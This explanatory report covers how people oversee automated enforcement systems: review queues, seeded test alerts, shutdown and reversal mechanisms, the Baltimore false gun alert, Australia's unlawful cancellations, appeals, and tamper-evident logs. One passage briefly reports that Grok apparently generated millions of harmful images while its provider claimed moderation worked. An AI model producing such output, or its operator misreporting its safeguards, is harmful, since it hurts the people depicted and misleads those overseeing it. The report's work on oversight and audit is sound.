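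With sampled review, a second person checks only a random selection of alerts. This measures the first reviewer's work but protects few of the people affected. If a supervisor rechecks a tenth of the 181 confirmed alerts, about 163 travellers still depend on one person's judgement. Sampling suits actions that are mild and easy to undo, such as a warning letter. A second person should check every alert before it leads to an arrest or an account closure.

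An operator can also find out whom the model misses by checking a sample of the people it did not flag. This works fairly well for common offences. In the earlier motorway example, the model at the lower threshold missed 50 phone users among some 97,000 unflagged drivers, so a sample of 10,000 photographs would contain about five of them. It fails for rare targets. Only 10 of the 998,910 unflagged travellers are wanted, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. By a standard rule of thumb, finding none in 10,000 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. Across all the unflagged travellers, that would still allow about 300 missed targets, three times the actual number of wanted travellers. The sample therefore could not distinguish a model that misses 10 wanted people from one that misses all 100.

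### Testing reviewers with known alerts

An operator can measure attention more directly by adding alerts it knows are false to the queue and counting how many the reviewer confirms. If the reviewer confirms 5 out of 50, the estimated error rate is 10%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. With 50 mistakes in 500 test alerts, the range narrows to between 8% and 13%. Adding 500 test alerts over ten working days, at 50 a day, would increase the workload in the example by about 5%. The operator could then compare error rates at the beginning and end of a shift, or measure how much they rise when reviewers have to work faster.

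The queue also needs test alerts that are known to be correct. Otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Choosing the false alerts takes care, because easy examples make reviewers look better than they are. Mistakes that have already got past a reviewer are a good source. For instance, the Greek fines that drivers overturned would make fair tests if they involved unclear identification, but not if they involved a medical exemption, because failing those would show only that the reviewer needed more information.

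The operator must also make sure a test alert can never lead to a real fine or stop. The software should remove it as soon as the reviewer has decided, and store the result separately. It would be fair to tell staff that the queue contains tests, without saying which alerts they are. A manager who punishes each missed test may teach reviewers to reject every doubtful case.

### Air passengers in the European Union

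European air passenger screening shows the effect of a low base rate on a very large scale. Airlines send booking data, called passenger name records, to a passenger information unit in each member state. Software checks the data against databases of wanted people and objects, and against preset criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff in the unit must review each match individually before passing it to the police or another authority.

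In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six of the people the software identified turned out on review to be incorrect matches, according to European Commission figures cited by the EU's Court of Justice in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, cites Commission figures for 2019 showing that the software picked out 0.59% of passengers for further examination and the units passed on 0.11%. For every million passengers, that is 5,900 matches and 1,100 referrals. Slightly more than four in five matches were not passed on, a little below the Court's ratio.

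These figures show that reviewers reject many matches, but they don't measure the reviewers' accuracy, because a match counts as incorrect whenever a reviewer says it is. A referral means only that the unit saw grounds for a closer look, not that the passenger did anything wrong.

The CJEU set out what a proper review requires, though it did not test the reviewers either. Member states must give staff clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must also check for discriminatory results and withhold a match if they find no basis for reasonable suspicion. The units must document each review so that others can verify its lawfulness. When the police decide what to do, they must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the software's. Common criteria should make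 decisions more uniform, but they cannot make two reviewers' mistakes independent, because everyone who faithfully applies a wrong criterion will make the same error.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. One reason was that such systems could make individual review redundant, because people might be unable to work out why the program had produced a match. Staff can check a database match against the entry itself, but with an unexplained match they are in the same position as the reviewer who sees only a score.

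More recent German figures show specialists passing on a higher share of hits. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* gives government data for 2024, when the system covered about 153 million passengers. Comparison with databases produced 207,409 technical hits, and specialists passed about 90,000 of them, or 43%, to the border authorities. The German figure covers one country and only database hits, while the Court's ratio also includes matches against preset criteria, so the higher share does not necessarily mean that matching has improved.

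heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the federal police office that runs the German system, puts the number of suspects arrested at 1,525. That is about one for every 59 referrals. The other 58 were not all mistakes, since border officers may question or search someone without making an arrest, but the gap is a reminder that passing a match to the border settles very little about the passenger.

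### Queensland's cameras

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras have a more elaborate review process than passenger screening, with one check at the vendor and two at the state revenue office. For every million assessments in 2024, the model flagged about 13,000, the vendor passed on about 660, and the office issued about 550 fines. The model can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so these are not rates per driver.

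The revenue office's rejection rate may be low because the vendor's reviewers have already removed nearly all the mistakes, or because the office's staff tend to agree with cases they know someone has already confirmed. The audit's statistics don't include how often the two revenue reviewers disagree, which would help somewhat in deciding between these explanations, or results from seeded test alerts, which would help more.

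If the revenue office sees more of each photograph than the cropped version shown to the vendor's reviewers, its staff have evidence that those reviewers lacked, which may help keep the two groups' mistakes independent.

The Queensland Audit Office considered the programme's governance well suited to overseeing its risks, with a board, defined roles and accuracy targets in the vendor's contract. It listed inadequate human review among the programme's possible ethical risks. But the transport department had not assessed whether its safeguards, which include the human review, were complete and effective. The department had relied mainly on privacy impact assessments, which only partly covered data security, discrimination and accountability. Its weekly audits don't assess the safeguards either, because they measure how well the model agrees with people and treat people's judgement as correct.

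### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of software that analysed camera images in real time at large events, including the Paris Olympics. The software looked for situations such as people entering forbidden areas, abandoned objects, dangerous crowding and fires, and could not identify individuals. It turned out to be much harder to judge whether these alerts were correct than it is for passenger screening and traffic cameras, which look for specific people or offences.

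The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) describes four operators that organised the checks differently. At SNCF, the national railway, eight video operators received alerts on their usual screens and looked at nearby cameras to see what had happened. RATP, which runs much of the Paris transport network, put reviewers in a separate room. They worked in pairs when in doubt and reported serious cases to a security post, which decided whether to send anyone. The Paris police used specially trained video operators in their command centres, and Cannes used municipal police officers. Their results were as follows:

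| Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 516 | 14 reports to the security post |
| SNCF, six events over 56 days | 1,552 | At least 656 | 7 interventions in the whole trial, including earlier tests |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | 45 | 55 alerts that led the command room to act |
| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | No count | No interventions on the ground |

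The RATP figures show why a high share of correct alerts can mislead. In three out of four alerts, the software had found what it was set to find, yet fewer than one alert in a hundred went to the security post. The committee distinguishes technical false positives, where the software misreads the image, from operational ones, where it reads the image correctly but the event is of no interest. A maintenance worker on the tracks is an operational false positive, because the worker is in a forbidden area but is supposed to be there. RATP also attributed the small number of reports to the unusually large number of security staff already in its stations, so the other alerts were not all worthless.

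Abandoned-object alerts produced both kinds of error. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 of them and classed 168 as false. The software had mostly mistaken station furniture, puddles or reflections for luggage. Of the 102 real objects, 81 were cleaning equipment, which left 21 alerts worth attention, about one in thirteen. The software also sometimes classified people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects, so an operator who carelessly confirmed an alert could have sent security staff to deal with someone who was resting.

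During the festival in Cannes, 17 cameras produced more alerts than officers could review. The alerts averaged two a minute around the clock for 13 days, with one officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them and never got to the other 11,555. For later events, the city raised the threshold and worked with the vendor on the camera settings, and officers found the alerts more manageable. One of these later alerts led to the only check on the ground. Officers went to a funfair to investigate a weapon and found a blunt sword that someone had won as a prize.

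In live use, neither of the two products tested marked the person or object that had caused an alert, and the operators disagreed about whether they should. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without being influenced by one. SNCF's approach should make the human check more independent of the model, but a reviewer who doesn't know where to look may miss a small object in a crowded station. A compromise would be to show the marker only after the reviewer has given a first opinion. The Comité d'évaluation noted that a marker could also help staff understand why an alert was wrong, but it had no comparison of the two approaches.

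A report by the French Sénat found the trial's results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. In 2026 the government proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to extend the trial from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030. Opponents there proposed keeping the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system works.

The largest gap in the evidence is the number of events the software missed. To count these, people would have to watch the same footage and compare what they saw with the alerts. The committee asked several times for this to be done on a sample, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. Several had also set the software to raise fewer alerts, which gave their staff fewer alerts to check but may have made it miss more events. RATP, for example, set the speed threshold for detecting crowd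 movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Nobody can tell from this whether no dangerous movements occurred or the software missed them.

Operators can sometimes check with little effort whether the software has missed anything. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, it detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone, and the committee asked whether it had missed any others. The police had not checked. When they did, at the committee's request, they found that only those two patrols had entered, so the software had missed none that day. The committee would have liked operators to create such tests deliberately, by leaving a bag in a station, simulating a fire or sending someone into a closed area. Staged events avoid the problem with random samples, because the operator knows how many there are. They can also test the reviewers along with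 the model, provided that the reviewers do not know which day an event will be staged.

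## Stopping, overriding and reversing an enforcement action

Finding a false alert helps the person it concerns only if somebody can stop the resulting action. An overseer may need to reject one alert, reverse an action already taken, suspend a whole category of actions or shut the system down. Each needs its own technical mechanism, and an operator that can do one often cannot do the others.

### Four kinds of intervention

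For a person to be able to reject an alert, the software has to hold it until they decide, so that no fine or police call begins in the meantime. The rejection must also close the case everywhere, so every copy of the alert needs the same identifying number. If a camera vendor rejects a photograph that the police have already filed under their own number, police staff cannot tell that their copy is void.

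Reversing an action requires a list of everything the action set off. Suppose a driver wrongly receives a fine and demerit points, loses her licence because of the points, and then pays more for insurance. Cancelling the fine returns her money, but the points, the licence and the insurance premium are in three other sets of records. The operator can correct those only if it recorded her earlier situation and everyone it told. Some harm, such as a night in a cell, can't be undone, so "reversing" an arrest mostly means apologising and paying compensation.

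To suspend a category of actions, an operator must be able to stop all fines from one camera, or all penalties under one section of a law, without stopping other actions. Developers therefore have to label each action with its camera, model version and legal basis. The switch for suspending a category should sit where actions leave the system, because a switch further upstream may miss an action that arrives by another route. Somebody also has to decide what happens to cases already in the queue and letters already at the printer.

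The shutdown control has to work when the software is faulty, so it should not depend on that software. Because a shutdown stops useful work as well as harmful work, the operator also needs another way to do the essential parts of the job. A road agency can switch off the cameras that detect drivers using phones and lose only some fines, but a benefit office whose system also pays people has to keep the payments going by other means.

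Overseers who know what has gone wrong can usually choose a narrow intervention, such as suspending the one gantry where low sun causes false alerts. If they know only that fines have doubled, it is safer to stop more of the system while they find out why.

### Time limits and defaults

An intervention has to arrive before the harm does. Let r be the time an overseer takes to decide, d the time the decision takes to reach whoever carries out the action, and w the time between the alert and the first harm that nobody can undo. Intervention can work only if:

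r + d < w

The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg gave its operator 0.2 seconds to intervene, whereas a camera fine leaves days or weeks. Operators can often lengthen this window, w, by delaying the action. Delay does little harm when the action is a fine, but people may die if it holds up the response to a gun alert.

Operators also have to choose what the system does by default if nobody responds. At the Cannes film festival, the thousands of alerts that officers never reached lapsed. If the default had been to act, the system would have acted on all of them without review.

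Michigan's unemployment agency chose a harmful default when it treated unanswered questionnaires as evidence of fraud. From 2013 its MiDAS system searched benefit claims for signs of fraud and sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If someone didn't answer within ten days, often because the questionnaire hadn't reached them, the system could record fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with heavy penalties. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

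Reasonable defaults differ with the action:

| Action | If no reviewer responds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Camera fine | The alert expires | A missed fine does little harm |
| Benefit cut | The payment continues | The claimant may have nothing else to live on |
| Frozen bank account | The freeze ends after a short fixed period | A brief freeze may stop a theft, but a long one can leave rent unpaid |
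| Suspected gun | The alert passes to another reviewer within seconds | Both ignoring it and sending armed police could be disastrous |

The last row is the hardest to decide. Suppose that 1% of the gun alerts reaching a school need a police response. Sending officers to every unanswered alert would then be justified only if ignoring a real threat were at least 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. Many parents would accept that ratio, but the family of a child held at gunpoint by police after a false alert might not. An operator can mostly avoid the choice by having enough reviewers on duty. If an unreviewed alert goes to the police, the officers should know that no person has checked it.

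### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches footage from its security cameras for objects resembling guns. The software flagged him, and staff at the company that makes it reviewed the alert and forwarded it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

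Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a representative of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

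Police drew their guns on the student and handcuffed him, but he had no weapon. He and three friends sued in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that eight officers came, forced all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

The reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes, which left 17 minutes for the cancellation to reach the police before the first officer arrived. In the formula, r was small and w was ample, but the decision never reached the people who acted.

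Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the cancellation was missed, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, quotes the findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came by text message, and the investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook it. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

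The district had sent the cancellation, but the principal missed it because nothing on the enlarged picture on their phone showed that the alert was no longer live. The principal's report then started a second chain of messages, from the resource officer to the precinct to the patrol cars, that passed the alert on as an ordinary report of an armed person.

The police could still have caught the mistake, since a police representative had helped cancel the alert eleven minutes before the principal's call. The Banner reports that ten of the fifteen people who received the notification worked for the police department. Yet the officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation, according to the complaint. The students also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would not have updated when the alert's status changed. More generally,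 the inspector general found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

In the official findings, investigators attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand as well as the object in it, which corrects the popular account that the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. The investigators found no racial bias in the software. The student's grandfather is not persuaded and has asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that the finding about the software does not answer.

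#### Making a cancellation reach everyone

The principal was one of the staff who received alerts and cancellations "for awareness", in the district's words, while the safety office made the decisions. Each additional recipient of an alert adds a risk, because anyone who misses the cancellation may still act on the alert. Most would do nothing, but one phone call is enough to bring the police. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of overlooking the cancellation, the chance that at least one does is 3% with three recipients and 14% with fifteen.

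Cancellation was also the normal outcome. Between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% of the alerts that the company forwarded to the district required anyone to notify the police. The software was not necessarily wrong in the other cases, since some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. But the route for calling off a response was used far more often than the route for starting one, so it should have had at least as much design effort.

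The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see the same thing, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. It also told them to contact senior officials directly with any concerns. Training may help, but it relies on a frightened person remembering the procedure while looking at what may be a gun. A software change would be more dependable. When an alert is cancelled, the software could cover the image with a large notice, or close it on every phone that has it open.

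The police need the same information in a form that a caller can pass on accurately by phone. One way is to give each alert a short number, which the dispatcher asks for and looks up before sending anyone. A caller without a number might have seen a gun directly, so the dispatcher should still send help. If the lookup shows a cancellation, the dispatcher can ring the reviewers while officers are on their way and tell those officers what the reviewers decided. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call, which would probably have been enough time to do this.

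Buyers can insist on such features. After Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018, federal auditors examined how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) oversaw the messaging platform that had carried it, according to Maui Now's *Inspector General Report Released on False Missile Alert Incident*. HSToday reports that FEMA had only recommended certain critical functions to vendors of alerting software as "best practices", and that the auditors advised it to make them mandatory. A school district has less power than FEMA, but it can specify in its contract how the software must handle cancelled alerts, and test this before paying.

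The students want a stronger intervention, in effect a temporary shutdown. They are asking a court to bar the district and the police from using Omnilert until adequate verification procedures and training are in place. That would prevent another false alarm of this kind, but it would also remove whatever warning the system gives of a real gun. How much warning it gives is disputed. In a separate lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert was running there and did not detect the gunman's weapon.

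### Australia's automatic cancellations

In Baltimore County, people made the right decision but it did not get through, whereas under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework a decision that the law required was never made. The framework, which began in 2018, penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. Its largely automated computer system applies programmed rules, so the case concerns automation in general more than AI.

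Job seekers collect demerits for missed tasks and can eventually enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure could lead to cancellation of their income support. Anyone whose support was cancelled lost four weeks of payments and had to apply again. Until April 2022, the law said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected the excuse also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be, for example, if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

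The computer system did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how it handled cancellations. An official at Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The screen gave officials no option to decide against cancellation, and they did not consider doing so on their own. The system made 985 unlawful cancellations in this way between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people, according to the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

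A person was involved in every one of these cases, unlike in Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that used averaged income figures to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A royal commission called Robodebt's removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". The compliance framework kept officials involved, but in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power only over the finding about the excuse and not over the penalty, unless they falsely recorded that they had accepted the excuse.

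#### How the missing decision went unnoticed

The employment department, which sets the policy, had intended the new wording to reflect existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require. Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, when it asked what removing "must" would mean and called a discussion of the draft "critically important". After a meeting, the employment department repeated that no processes would change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

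Later quality checks missed the error because the checkers shared the same assumption. They asked whether officials had followed the procedure, and officials had. Reviewers could have kept checking individual cases indefinitely without finding the error, because no single file would have looked unusual. To find it, someone had to compare the program with the statute.

#### A slow and leaky suspension

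External lawyers advising on another matter raised the problem in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the warning. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened during those months.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that by March it knew enough to stop. By carrying on, the department had passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers. Continuing unlawful cancellations took four weeks' income from people already living below the poverty line. That was much more harmful than pausing lawful ones for a few months, which would have meant paying some people whom the government could have penalised.

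The suspension also had gaps. After it began, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the law, which covers people who do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks. The department stopped those cancellations on 24 September 2024. At about the same time, it discovered that the system had been counting the four weeks from the notice of a person's original failure instead of the notice telling them to reconnect, which gave people two days less than they should have had.

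Word of the pause also did not reach everyone who needed it. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending a letter warning that a further failure might lead to cancellation. The department did not publish revised guidelines for employment service providers, the outside companies that record most missed tasks, until June 2025. Job seekers could therefore still fear a penalty that the government had stopped imposing. An agency that suspends a category has to change its letters and instructions as well as the program.

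#### Repayment and restart

By 1 December 2025, Services Australia had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. The department compensated only people it believed would have kept their payments if an official had exercised the discretion properly. Others could send further evidence, and anyone with additional losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to claim separately.

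The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this unfair because people had to find records up to three years old to correct the government's own mistake. The department had reason to look at cases individually, since the compensation scheme it used requires evidence of actual loss and some people might lawfully have lost their payments anyway. But it could not know what an official would have decided in 2022, because no official had made a decision. An operator that failed to make a required decision has little basis for asking the affected person to prove what the decision would have been.

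The restart has been more cautious. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), the department's secretary planned to resume decisions under the four-week rule and decisions to suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work on 26 October 2026, if tests of the system and safeguards succeeded. Cancellations for persistent failures were to wait until the government had ensured human involvement where the law requires it, probably in early 2027. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists a decision on 19 October 2026 to resume some of the paused elements. Restarting by category lets the department test each kind of decision separately, which it did not do when the law changed in 2022.

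### Appeals

An appeal lets the person affected by an enforcement action intervene in it. Unlike a reviewer, that person has no power to stop the action, so the appeals process has to provide it. To do so, the process must notify the person, give reasons for the action, have a human decide the appeal and, in most cases, suspend the penalty until that decision.

Notice has to reach the person early enough to be useful. A message sent to an online account the person no longer uses does little good, as the Michigan case showed. Where the consequences are serious, an operator should try a second channel and record whether the message arrived, not just that the system sent it.

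The reasons given for an enforcement action have to be specific enough for the person to answer them. A driver who is told only that she was using a phone can only deny it, but if she sees the photograph, she can point out that her hand is empty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's penalty letters did not explain its decisions well enough, and recommended that each letter say why the agency had rejected that person's excuse. People also need to know that they can appeal. In one of the four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the official did not mention the right to a review.

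A job seeker reached the Penalty Zone after five demerits from a provider and an assessment by Services Australia of whether the person could meet the requirements. Nobody could seek a review of the demerits or the assessment. An appeal against the final penalty is worth less if the job seeker cannot also challenge the decisions that led to it.

#### What a conversation can change

The Australian figures show how much a human decision-maker can learn by asking the job seeker what happened. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. It overturned 27% of them, or about 4,900, after a discussion with the job seeker. Medical conditions accounted for 21% of the overturned reports, and confusion about what the person had to do accounted for another 21%. In 7%, there had been no failure, for instance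 because the person had attended on time.

Most of these facts would not appear in even an accurate attendance record. A better detection system would still have found the missed appointment, but it would have had no more information about the illness. The person hearing an appeal therefore needs authority to consider new facts, and should not be the one who confirmed the original alert.

The same figures support holding the penalty back in the meantime. People with few or no demerits had five business days to explain themselves or re-engage before the system suspended their payments, but people in the Penalty Zone had their payments suspended immediately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman argued that the 27% rate indicated many inappropriate suspensions, and recommended that people in the Penalty Zone ideally get the five days too. An immediate penalty also makes the appeal less likely to succeed,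 because a person without money for food or a phone bill will find it harder to argue with a government office.

Holding back is not always possible. A bank that unfreezes a suspicious account as soon as its holder objects may be helping a thief who has taken it over. In such cases the operator can limit the action, for instance by blocking large transfers but allowing payments for rent and groceries, and set itself a short deadline to answer the objection. If it misses the deadline, the restriction should end.

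#### What overturn rates measure

An overturn rate can be very different from the error rate, because people who believe they have been wronged are more likely to appeal. Greek drivers won 12% of their objections to digital traffic fines, but those successful objections amounted to 2% of all the fines issued, and the true share of wrong fines is unknown.

The gap between the share of appealed decisions that are overturned and the overall error rate can be much larger for online platforms. EU law lets users take disputes over removed posts and suspended accounts to certified out-of-court bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and is wrong about 5,000 of them. If 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed go to such a body, and 1% of the others do, it receives 500 justified complaints and 950 unjustified ones. A body that decides every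 case correctly will overturn 34% of the removals it reviews, although only 5% of all the removals were wrong.

Missing evidence can raise the overturn rate. If the platform fails to hand over the post in 300 of the 950 unjustified cases, and the body then finds for the user by default, the rate rises to 55% even though the platform's moderators made no additional mistakes. Published rates are hard to interpret unless they separate default decisions from those made after someone examined the post.

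The Australian 27% has less of this bias because Services Australia routinely investigated reported failures in the Penalty Zone rather than waiting for complaints. But it still describes people with a long record of reported failures, who may have had more illness or upheaval than other job seekers. When the employment department used its own records to check providers' reports at earlier stages, it removed 17% to 19% of them. The lower rate might mean that providers made fewer mistakes at those stages, or that a desk review misses facts that would come out in a conversation. Finding out which would require taking a random sample of reports from every stage and calling each person concerned.

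## Records that show what the system and its users did

Someone hearing a driver's appeal can ask the driver what happened, but needs records to find out what the system did. If the software did not save the score and threshold behind an alert in March, they may be impossible to recover in September. The operator therefore has to decide what the system will log before it issues its first alert.

### What an entry has to contain

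The most basic log records only who searched which database and when, for example that officer 22 searched the camera database at 14:02 on 3 March. An auditor could use it to count each officer's searches and notice if one officer makes far more than his colleagues. It would not show whose car he looked for, what reason he gave, or what happened to the driver.

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs much more. For the driver who was scratching her ear, a full entry might look like this:

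| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Photograph 88213 | Did the picture show a phone? |
| Model version | 4.2 | Did this version have a known fault? |
| Threshold | 0.7, set by manager 5 on 1 March | Had somebody lowered it? |
| Output | Phone alert, score 0.81 | Was the alert close to the threshold? |
| User | Reviewer 17 | Who looked at it? |
| Stated purpose | Routine check of phone alerts | Did this person have a reason to look? |
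| Human verdict and reason | Confirmed after 6 seconds, "dark object in right hand" | What did the reviewer think they saw? |
| Action | Notice 5521 sent to registered owner | What has to be undone if this was wrong? |
| Override | Officer 31 withdrew the notice on 2 May | Who corrected it, and when? |

A version number is useful only if the operator also keeps a copy of that version, so that the original input can be run through it again. Systems that keep learning after each decision are even harder to check, because the model that scored a claim in the morning may have changed by the afternoon. If software picks people for inspection at random, the log also needs the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its sequence of random choices. With the seed, an auditor can repeat the draw and see whether it picks the same people.

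The log also has to cover searches and changes to settings, since neither produces an alert. The EU's AI Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises these as the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match. A log with only these items would show who checked a match but not what they decided.

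An operator can make missing decisions easier to spot by logging each case before anyone decides it. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a working draft for the engineers who write internet standards, applies this to AI systems that refuse harmful requests. Its motivating case is Grok, a chatbot that, according to the draft, generated millions of harmful images around January 2026 while its provider said that moderation was working. Outsiders had no way to check whether the refusals had taken place. Under the proposal, the system logs an attempt before any safety check begins, and later logs exactly one outcome for it:

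attempts = refusals + completed requests + errors

The same sum works for camera alerts. If the log shows 500 alerts in a day, of which reviewers rejected 431, confirmed 60 and let 2 expire, then 7 have no outcome and somebody should find out why. They may be waiting for review. If the system logged alerts only when their cases ended, these 7 would be missing from the log.

### Hashes and hash chains

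A complete entry is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Kamimura's earlier draft, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (2026), points out that ordinary logs are usually under the operator's sole control, and that someone with access can change, delete or reorder entries without leaving a trace. Tamper-evident logs let others detect such changes, though they don't prevent them.

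They rely on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice create a second document with the same hash as the first.

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text together with the previous hash. Here is a chain with three entries, using invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which run to 64 characters:

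| Entry | Text | Software hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, officer 22, plate KTR 481, stolen car | Text of entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:31, officer 8, plate BNX 207, hit and run | Text of entry 2 and 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 09:40, officer 8, plate LDW 660, hit and run | Text of entry 3 and b204 | 55d9 |

Suppose officer 22 later changes the plate in entry 1. The entry's hash becomes, say, 90af, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If he replaces the stored hash too, entry 2's hash no longer matches, because the software computed b204 from 7c1e. He can recompute the hashes of entries 2 and 3, but the chain will then end in a hash other than 55d9.

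A computer can recompute even a long chain in seconds, so the chain gives no protection unless somebody beyond the officer's reach has kept a copy of 55d9. That copy is also needed to detect deletion. If he removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in b204, and only someone who knows it used to end in 55d9 will notice.

### Merkle trees

To confirm that the first entry belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, an auditor has to work through all the later ones, which is slow and requires access to a lot of other people's data. A Merkle tree arranges the same hashes so that the check is short and reveals almost nothing about the other entries.

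The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Site owners watch the logs for certificates that they never asked for. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, note that the method would work for any kind of data, and explain it with a tree of seven entries. With the labels changed, it looks like this:

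```
                    root
                 /        \
           H1234            H567
          /     \          /    \
       H12       H34     H56     H7
      /   \     /   \    /  \
    H1    H2  H3    H4  H5   H6
```

H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to a single hash called the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

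An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 4, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes, H3, H12 and H567. The auditor then:

1. hashes entry 4 to get H4;
2. combines H3 with H4 to get H34;
3. combines H12 with H34 to get H1234;
4. combines H1234 with H567, and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, entry 4 is in the log exactly as shown. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes 32 bytes. A log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. A driver could check that the entry about her is the one the operator logged at the time, without seeing anyone else's.

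A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all of an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H1234, on Monday, when the log had four entries. On Friday the log has seven entries and a new root, and the operator supplies H567. If combining H1234 with H567 gives Friday's root, the first four entries have not changed. Some proofs need more hashes (growing from three entries to seven takes four), but a proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

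### Why outsiders have to keep the root

The auditor could run these checks only because she had a root to compare against. An operator that holds every copy of the root can alter an entry, rebuild the tree, and produce valid proofs for the new version.

An operator can also keep two trees. A police force might show its own inspectors a log that includes officer 22's search, and show an outside auditor one that omits it. Both logs would pass every test described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that, without further safeguards, users have to treat the operator as a trusted third party. The inspectors and the auditor can detect the deception by comparing roots, since two different trees cannot have the same root.

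Kamimura lists several ways to arrange this. People who check the log can exchange the roots they have received, or the operator can register its entries with more than one logging service or publish its roots in a public ledger. A police force could more simply send each new root to a court and an ombudsman. Each root is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about any driver, so there is little reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy or cost.

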